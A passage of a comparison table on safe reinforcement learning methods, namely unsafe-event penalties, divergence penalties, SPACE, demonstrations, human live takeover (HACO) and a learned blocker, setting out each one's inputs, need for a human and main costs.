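| Penalty for unsafe events | A list of unsafe events and a penalty | No | Yes, if the reward outweighs the penalty | Accidents, tuning, forgetting |
| Divergence penalty | Action probabilities and a strength | No | Partly, depending on the strength | Lasting bias if the suggestion is wrong |
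| SPACE | A policy and a cost limit | No | Yes, as the allowed distance grows | Violations early in training |
| Demonstrations | Recordings of the task | No | Only with further training | Many recordings, poor recovery from errors |
| Live takeover | Constant attention and correct actions | Yes | No | 50 minutes per run for HACO |
| Learned Blocker | Hours of labelled decisions | Yes | No, but it can find gaps | 4.5 hours in Pong, far more if danger is rare |
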